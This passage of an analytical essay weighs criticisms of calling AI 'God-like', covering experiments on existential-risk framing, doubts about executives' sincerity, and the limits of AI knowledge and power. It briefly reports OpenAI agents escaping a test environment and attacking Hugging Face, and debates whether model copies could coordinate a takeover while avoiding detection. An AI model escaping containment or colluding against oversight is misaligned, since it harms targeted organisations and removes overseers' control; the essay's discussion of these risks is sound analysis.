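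Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. They assigned some participants to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the items from real news stories in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

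Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines on the average rating. An asterisk marks an effect that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and a dash means the study did not use that measure.

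| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI could cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. If they had also distracted people from immediate harm, the other three rows should be negative, but only one is. That drop, in the second study, narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the third. The third study deserves more weight because it was larger and had each participant rate every statement, whereas the second used one statement per category. Its result is still compatible with a fall of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, so a large loss of concern is unlikely but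 a small one is possible. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

The experiments measured opinions soon after people had read a handful of headlines, and years of alarming coverage might have a different effect. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the researchers balanced the samples only for gender and ideology. A bigger limitation is that participants could rate two dangers equally high, while a legislator with time for one bill has to choose between them. Hoes was careful about this, and told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

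Critics now argue mainly that talk of God-like AI distracts institutions from the harms of present AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but considers the question still open for regulation, research funding and political agendas. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, points out that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. To show that this funding is a distraction, critics would also need to know where the money would otherwise have gone. A foundation that cares about extinction might have spent it on preventing pandemics, in which case people harmed by present AI lost nothing.

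Both sides cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI to support opposite conclusions. Swoboda and colleagues note that it covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as more distant dangers. O'Sullivan replies, in effect, that it mentioned civil rights and labour but reserved its most forceful obligations for the developers of very large models. Both descriptions are accurate. Talk of superintelligence was a distraction only if Biden would have done more about bias or workplace surveillance without it, and neither side shows that he would have.

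California is a better test, because its governor, Gavin Newsom, received bills of both kinds in 2024. He signed several on deepfakes and other present problems and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, partly because it overlooked the dangers of smaller models. In California, at least, warnings about future AI did not prevent laws on the harms it already causes.

### Sincerity

Many people doubt that executives believe their own warnings, because someone who thought a machine might kill everyone would presumably not build it. O'Sullivan calls the warnings of Altman and Musk "politics masked as predictions", since both men have run companies that develop the technology they warn about. But someone who is frightened of AI could still join the race for the reason Hogarth gave, which is that they believe everyone will be better off if their own organisation is in control. Anyone who wants to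 run an AI company also has a self-interested reason to believe this.

Lovely reasoned that if fear of extinction served the industry, the heads of the largest technology companies should be spreading it. Most were playing it down. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, Zuckerberg had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos thought the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Lovely found only one Big Tech leader at the time, Musk, who said outright that AI was an existential risk.

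This is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but weaker evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic. A large company with established products has a reputation to protect, while a start-up has to give investors and engineers a reason to choose it over a larger rival, and might gain from a story that would embarrass Microsoft.

Lovely's second piece of evidence is that Altman toned down his warnings. In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He was still willing to sign the statement on extinction in May 2023. But by that November he was saying that he did not think "we're all going to go extinct", and his September 2024 essay on the coming age of intelligence did not mention the possibility. Lovely argues that the early fears were real and that Altman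 muted them as investors, lawyers and regulators began to matter more. If the warnings had been good for business, he would have had good reason to continue them.

The same history could also mean that Altman used fear to raise money and recruit staff while OpenAI was small, and stopped once he had a successful product. Musk was already worried about AI when he co-founded the company, so a warning would have been an effective way to win his support. Lovely allows for this possibility when he writes that if the companies ever needed doomsday fears to attract investors, "they definitely don't anymore". He also quotes an AI company employee who had discussed the matter privately with most of the people involved and thought their concern was usually genuine. This is some evidence of sincerity, although the employee is anonymous and works in the industry.

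Later events complicate both explanations. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of possible cybersecurity dangers, and Altman wrote that the company had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The following month he said that models were becoming "superhuman" in some respects and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" (Axios, *AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). If Altman had stopped voicing fear because he no longer needed it for fundraising, he would have had little reason to start again, unless he thought it would help sell shares. Slowing the release is stronger evidence than his words because OpenAI had to give something up. It seems to have given up little, though, since it released Astra on 3 September and held back only the model's most powerful cyber capabilities for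 trusted testers.

Employees have less to gain than chief executives from frightening the public. In February, *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (Axios, 2026) reported that several safety staff at leading companies had gone public with their fears or quit in protest. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

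Staff would have little reason to invent these fears as a sales pitch, because a company cannot sell access to a model it never releases, and many of them probably own shares that would lose value if training stopped. But readers can't check anonymous accounts, and two dozen sources are too few to show what most of the staff think. A rumour that a company has something too powerful to release could also excite investors, even if the employees who started it did so only out of fear. Still, the report and the resignations together make it hard to claim that nobody inside the companies believes the warnings.

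Even complete sincerity would leave the other questions open. The founder of a drug company may truly believe in a medicine that later fails its trials, and her conviction may be what persuades people to fund it. Investors tend to prefer founders who believe in their work, so the most fervent speakers can attract money without anyone lying. Insincerity wouldn't prove the warnings false either, since a person who exaggerates to raise money may still be right. Lovely suggests listening instead to experts who have nothing to gain either way, such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who stayed out of the big technology companies and now warns of extinction. Bengio's independence removes one reason to distrust him, but he could still be wrong.

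## The objection that the phrase mystifies AI

Some critics say that divine language misleads listeners even when the speaker is sincere and has nothing to sell, because it hides how AI works, who controls it and what it cannot do. They make much the same complaint about milder terms such as "superhuman", "AGI" and even "artificial intelligence".

### What the critics say

Maciej Cegłowski made an early version of the objection in his 2016 Idle Words talk, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) brought it to new readers. He called belief in superintelligence "Religion 2.0". He said believers imagine building a machine that is omniscient, omnipotent and either benevolent or the Devil, rather than starting with faith in God. In his view, this lets even committed atheists have the comforts of religion, its urgency and its appeals for money. Cegłowski thought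 listeners could judge such a belief partly by looking at the people who hold it. In his example, if visitors in robes announce that a UFO is coming, you can reasonably send them away without refuting them.

How a movement looks from outside can be a reason for caution, but it can't show whether the movement's arguments are true. The people who eradicated smallpox also felt that their work was urgent and asked for money. Cegłowski added that AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment" with the technology of 2016. That is out of date, because researchers now test whether models will deceive people or break into networks.

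Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, worries about how such language affects people's view of themselves. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) argues that today's AI is not conscious, feels neither fear nor love, and has no sense of its place in the world. At a conference in September 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio, who had been warning of "superhuman" AI, how a system without empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. She shared his concern about putting powerful but unreliable systems into defence and critical infrastructure, but thought he could make that case without the word "superhuman".

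Vallor also objects to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which describes systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". This definition leaves out most of what people do for one another unpaid. Anyone who accepts it as a measure of intelligence can come to see a machine as more than human because it is more productive.

"God-like" can lead people to make a bigger version of this mistake, since they often think of a god as wiser and better than they are, not just more capable. Hogarth's definition requires neither wisdom nor consciousness. Vallor gives a good reason not to admire such a system, but lacking an inner life would not make the system safer. A machine that feels nothing could still design a pathogen, and its lack of moral intelligence would make it more worrying.

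Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, come closest to Hogarth's phrase when they write that talk of AGI plays into the idea of a "big, possibly benevolent robot god" that will rescue humanity if people give it the right values. They think those who expect paradise and those who fear extinction share this picture. They also complain that the term AGI has no agreed meaning. In a leaked agreement, Microsoft and OpenAI defined it by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit, while Mark Zuckerberg said he had no pithy definition. This vagueness let Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, dismiss worries about AI's carbon emissions by saying that AGI would solve climate change. Hanna and Bender suggest asking anyone who promises or threatens AGI what problems they are "papering over".

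Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) extends the complaint to the name of the whole field. She argues that "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that predict protein shapes, play Go, match faces and produce text, and sellers benefit when customers imagine one flexible intelligence behind them all. Fluent language strengthens the illusion. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple chatbot that mostly turned users' statements into questions, and was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. People who imagine that the machine has a mind may also overlook the workers behind it. Bender cites an estimate that about 80 per cent of the effort of making a machine-learning product goes into data.

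Her claim that these are all separate, purpose-built systems is the weakest part of the argument. It still holds for a Go program, but a single leading language model can write software, answer medical questions and prove theorems. Her point about labour is stronger, because a general model also depends on people's writing and on their ratings of its answers.

Timnit Gebru uses the same image to oppose the project. Her advice, "Don't attempt to build a God", makes the ambition sound foolish. It is also practical, because engineers can test a tool with a well-defined purpose by checking whether it does its job, but nobody can write a complete test for a machine meant to do everything. Hogarth remarked that many alignment researchers agreed with her, so the critics and the researchers they criticise are close on this point.

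### Knowledge and power

The word "god" misleads more or less depending on which god a listener has in mind. The gods of Greek myth quarrelled, made mistakes and tricked one another, and Ke Jie's "god of Go" was unbeatable only at a board game. Cegłowski's list describes the God of monotheism, who knows everything and can do anything, but the evidence from 2026 fits the Greek gods better.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with a colleague, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

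In November OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices therefore takes about n to the power of 2.25 arithmetic operations. Doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with eight for the method students learn. Decades of human effort had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true answer to be 2.

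OpenAI's matrix result also proves that no method of multiplying matrices can do better than 9/4. This limit would apply even to a superintelligence, and most of the computing time in today's neural networks goes to multiplying matrices.

The same company's agents are far less impressive on more routine work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much they were speeding up its own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents succeeded at an estimated 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. An all-knowing machine would not fail so often at a job that human engineers do every day. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's view that "humans are still central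 to AI development".

These figures are changing quickly. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The failures are good evidence that nobody had built God-like AI by late 2026, but Hogarth never said that anyone had. They are weak evidence about what companies could build in a few more years.

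One reason for the unevenness may be that some work is easier to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof, so a company can run thousands of agents and keep an attempt that works. No program can judge in the same way whether a research paper is worth publishing. In the researchers' first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, though, because engineers can also test the code that serves models.

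Knowledge does not guarantee power. Cegłowski pointed out that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into its carrier. He also thought that much of human intelligence lies in society rather than in individual minds, so Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a microchip if stranded on a desert island. An AI would similarly depend on power stations, factories and people, at least at first.

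But an AI with an internet connection isn't isolated like someone on a desert island. Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and launched a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. They did this without being anywhere near omnipotent.

### What intelligence cannot predict

One reader who commented on *The Compendium* suggested a firmer limit, objecting to its comparison with chess. Chess is perfectly predictable, the reader argued, but much of the real world is chaotic, meaning that tiny measurement errors grow until they ruin a forecast.

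Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every T days. An error that starts at size e will reach e × 2^(t/T) after t days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error passes some larger size E, after T × log₂(E/e) days. An AI with instruments a thousand times better would start with an error of e/1,000. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so after about 10T days the AI's error would reach e, the same error the old forecast started with.

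If T is two days, measurements a thousand times better would extend a ten-day forecast to about thirty days. A second thousandfold improvement would add only another twenty. To forecast the weather a year ahead, the AI would need measurements more than 10⁵³ times better than the original ones. Even that figure is too low, because in the real atmosphere small errors double faster than large ones. A more intelligent AI could build a better model of the air, but it would still lack measurements that nobody had taken. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving air, did not make next month's weather any easier to predict.

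An AI limited in this way could still be dangerous. It could pursue a goal by repeatedly correcting its course, as a pilot keeps a plane level without forecasting every gust. In a conflict, it would only have to predict better than its opponents, who face the same chaos. Some harmful plans need hardly any forecasting, since someone who releases a contagious virus does not have to know who will catch it. Chaos would also make it harder for people to work out in advance whether an AI's plan was safe.

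### One agent or many

The God of monotheism is a single being with a single will. A company can run millions of copies of a model at once, and readers of *The Compendium* disagreed about whether those copies would act as one. One reader thought that AI systems, like army officers, would find a coup hard to coordinate. This reader argued that people who warn that "the AI" will take over treat perhaps a billion copies of a future model as a single agent, and forget that the copies would have to organise a revolt, avoid detection and stay in control afterwards.

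Another reader replied that this would be much easier for copies than for people, because copies would share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and so would have very similar values. A developer could also give them all the same additional training at once. On this view, it makes more sense to treat the copies as one agent than to treat a nation as one. Someone else was more worried about a single system that improved itself and then made copies designed to work together.

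Similar values do not guarantee a common purpose. Two copies that each want to finish their own user's task, for example, could compete for the same computer. Copies would act as one only if they all cared about the same result in the world. The Navier–Stokes agents worked towards a single proof, but OpenAI had given them that goal, and forming a secret plan of their own is harder. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face is more troubling, because those agents had left the environment where OpenAI meant to keep them.

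Disagreement among the copies would not necessarily protect people either. The reader who doubted that the copies would stage a coup still expected AI systems to gain most of the world's wealth and power, lawfully and gradually.

### Mystery and choice

Critics suspect that AI developers like their products to seem mysterious, as gods do. Bender finds it "quite suspect" when developers describe the source of their systems' abilities as mysterious. She also doubts the abilities themselves, because companies infer them from scores on a limited set of tests. A model that seems to reason may only be reproducing patterns in how words follow one another. That claim is harder to defend for models that have produced new proofs, whether or not one calls the process reasoning.

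Some of the mystery is real, since engineers usually can't explain why a model gives one answer rather than another. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has compared increasingly autonomous AI to an "alien mind" because nobody can assume that it shares human values (reported in Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*). His comparison suggests that people don't understand AI well, but not that AI is wise or all-powerful.

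Other things are obscure only because companies keep them secret, such as the data used to train a model or the wages of the people who labelled that data. People can often decide who is responsible for a system without understanding how it works. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions on public tenders, to prevent corruption. Bender argues that such decisions very probably require judgement, and that officials who leave them to a chatbot are avoiding a duty that voters gave them. Voters can hold those officials to account without knowing anything about neural networks. Governments likewise approve some medicines based on trials before anyone fully understands how the medicines work.

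The pace of development is a choice too. Hanna and Bender complain that technology leaders describe AGI as if it were inevitable, and a listener may well think of a god's arrival as something to prepare for rather than vote on. Yet Fortune reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. One company's pause does not stop its rivals, so Hogarth and Leahy turned to governments. They used divine language to argue that people should prevent such a system from arriving, so a speaker can use that language without treating the system as inevitable.

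### A plainer name

Defenders of the phrase reply that a plain term understates the stakes, which was Hogarth's complaint about "AGI". Some of the critics' vocabulary supports that complaint. *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”* (Bender and Muldowney, 2026) calls language models "synthetic text extruding machines". Someone who knew the technology only by that name would not expect it to attack a company or solve a famous problem in mathematics.

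A speaker can convey danger without a vivid name, however. Epidemiologists can explain that a virus could kill millions of people without calling it godlike, and the 2023 statement on extinction gave its warning in one sentence that didn't mention a god. A literal warning is also easier to question. A listener who is told that an AI could kill everyone can ask how, but few people expect an explanation of how a god does things.

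Kapoor and colleagues want people to take AI seriously without expecting a superintelligence to remake society on its own. They sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. They reject what they call technological determinism, the view that a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. They write that many AI chief executives hold this view, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who rely mainly on slowing AI's improvement to keep society safe. People with the opposite view understand the obstacles but treat existing institutions as fixed.

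Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI will be transformative and that it faces obstacles. Two of them had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that a technology can be "normal" and still change the world, as electricity did. Their 2026 example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials would still take years. They ask how regulators could make trials faster, perhaps by testing some drugs in computer simulations. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the prospect of AI automating AI research seriously enough to plan regular tests for it.

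This account works better for benefits than for harms, because a terrorist with a new pathogen does not have to wait for trials and regulators as a drug developer does. Kapoor and colleagues answer that society should become more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Better-protected networks and faster vaccine production could limit the damage from a powerful but bounded AI, even if alignment failed. They would help much less against a system that could find new weaknesses faster than people could repair them. Changing the name does not settle how far AI can exceed human abilities, and whether resilience is enough depends on that.
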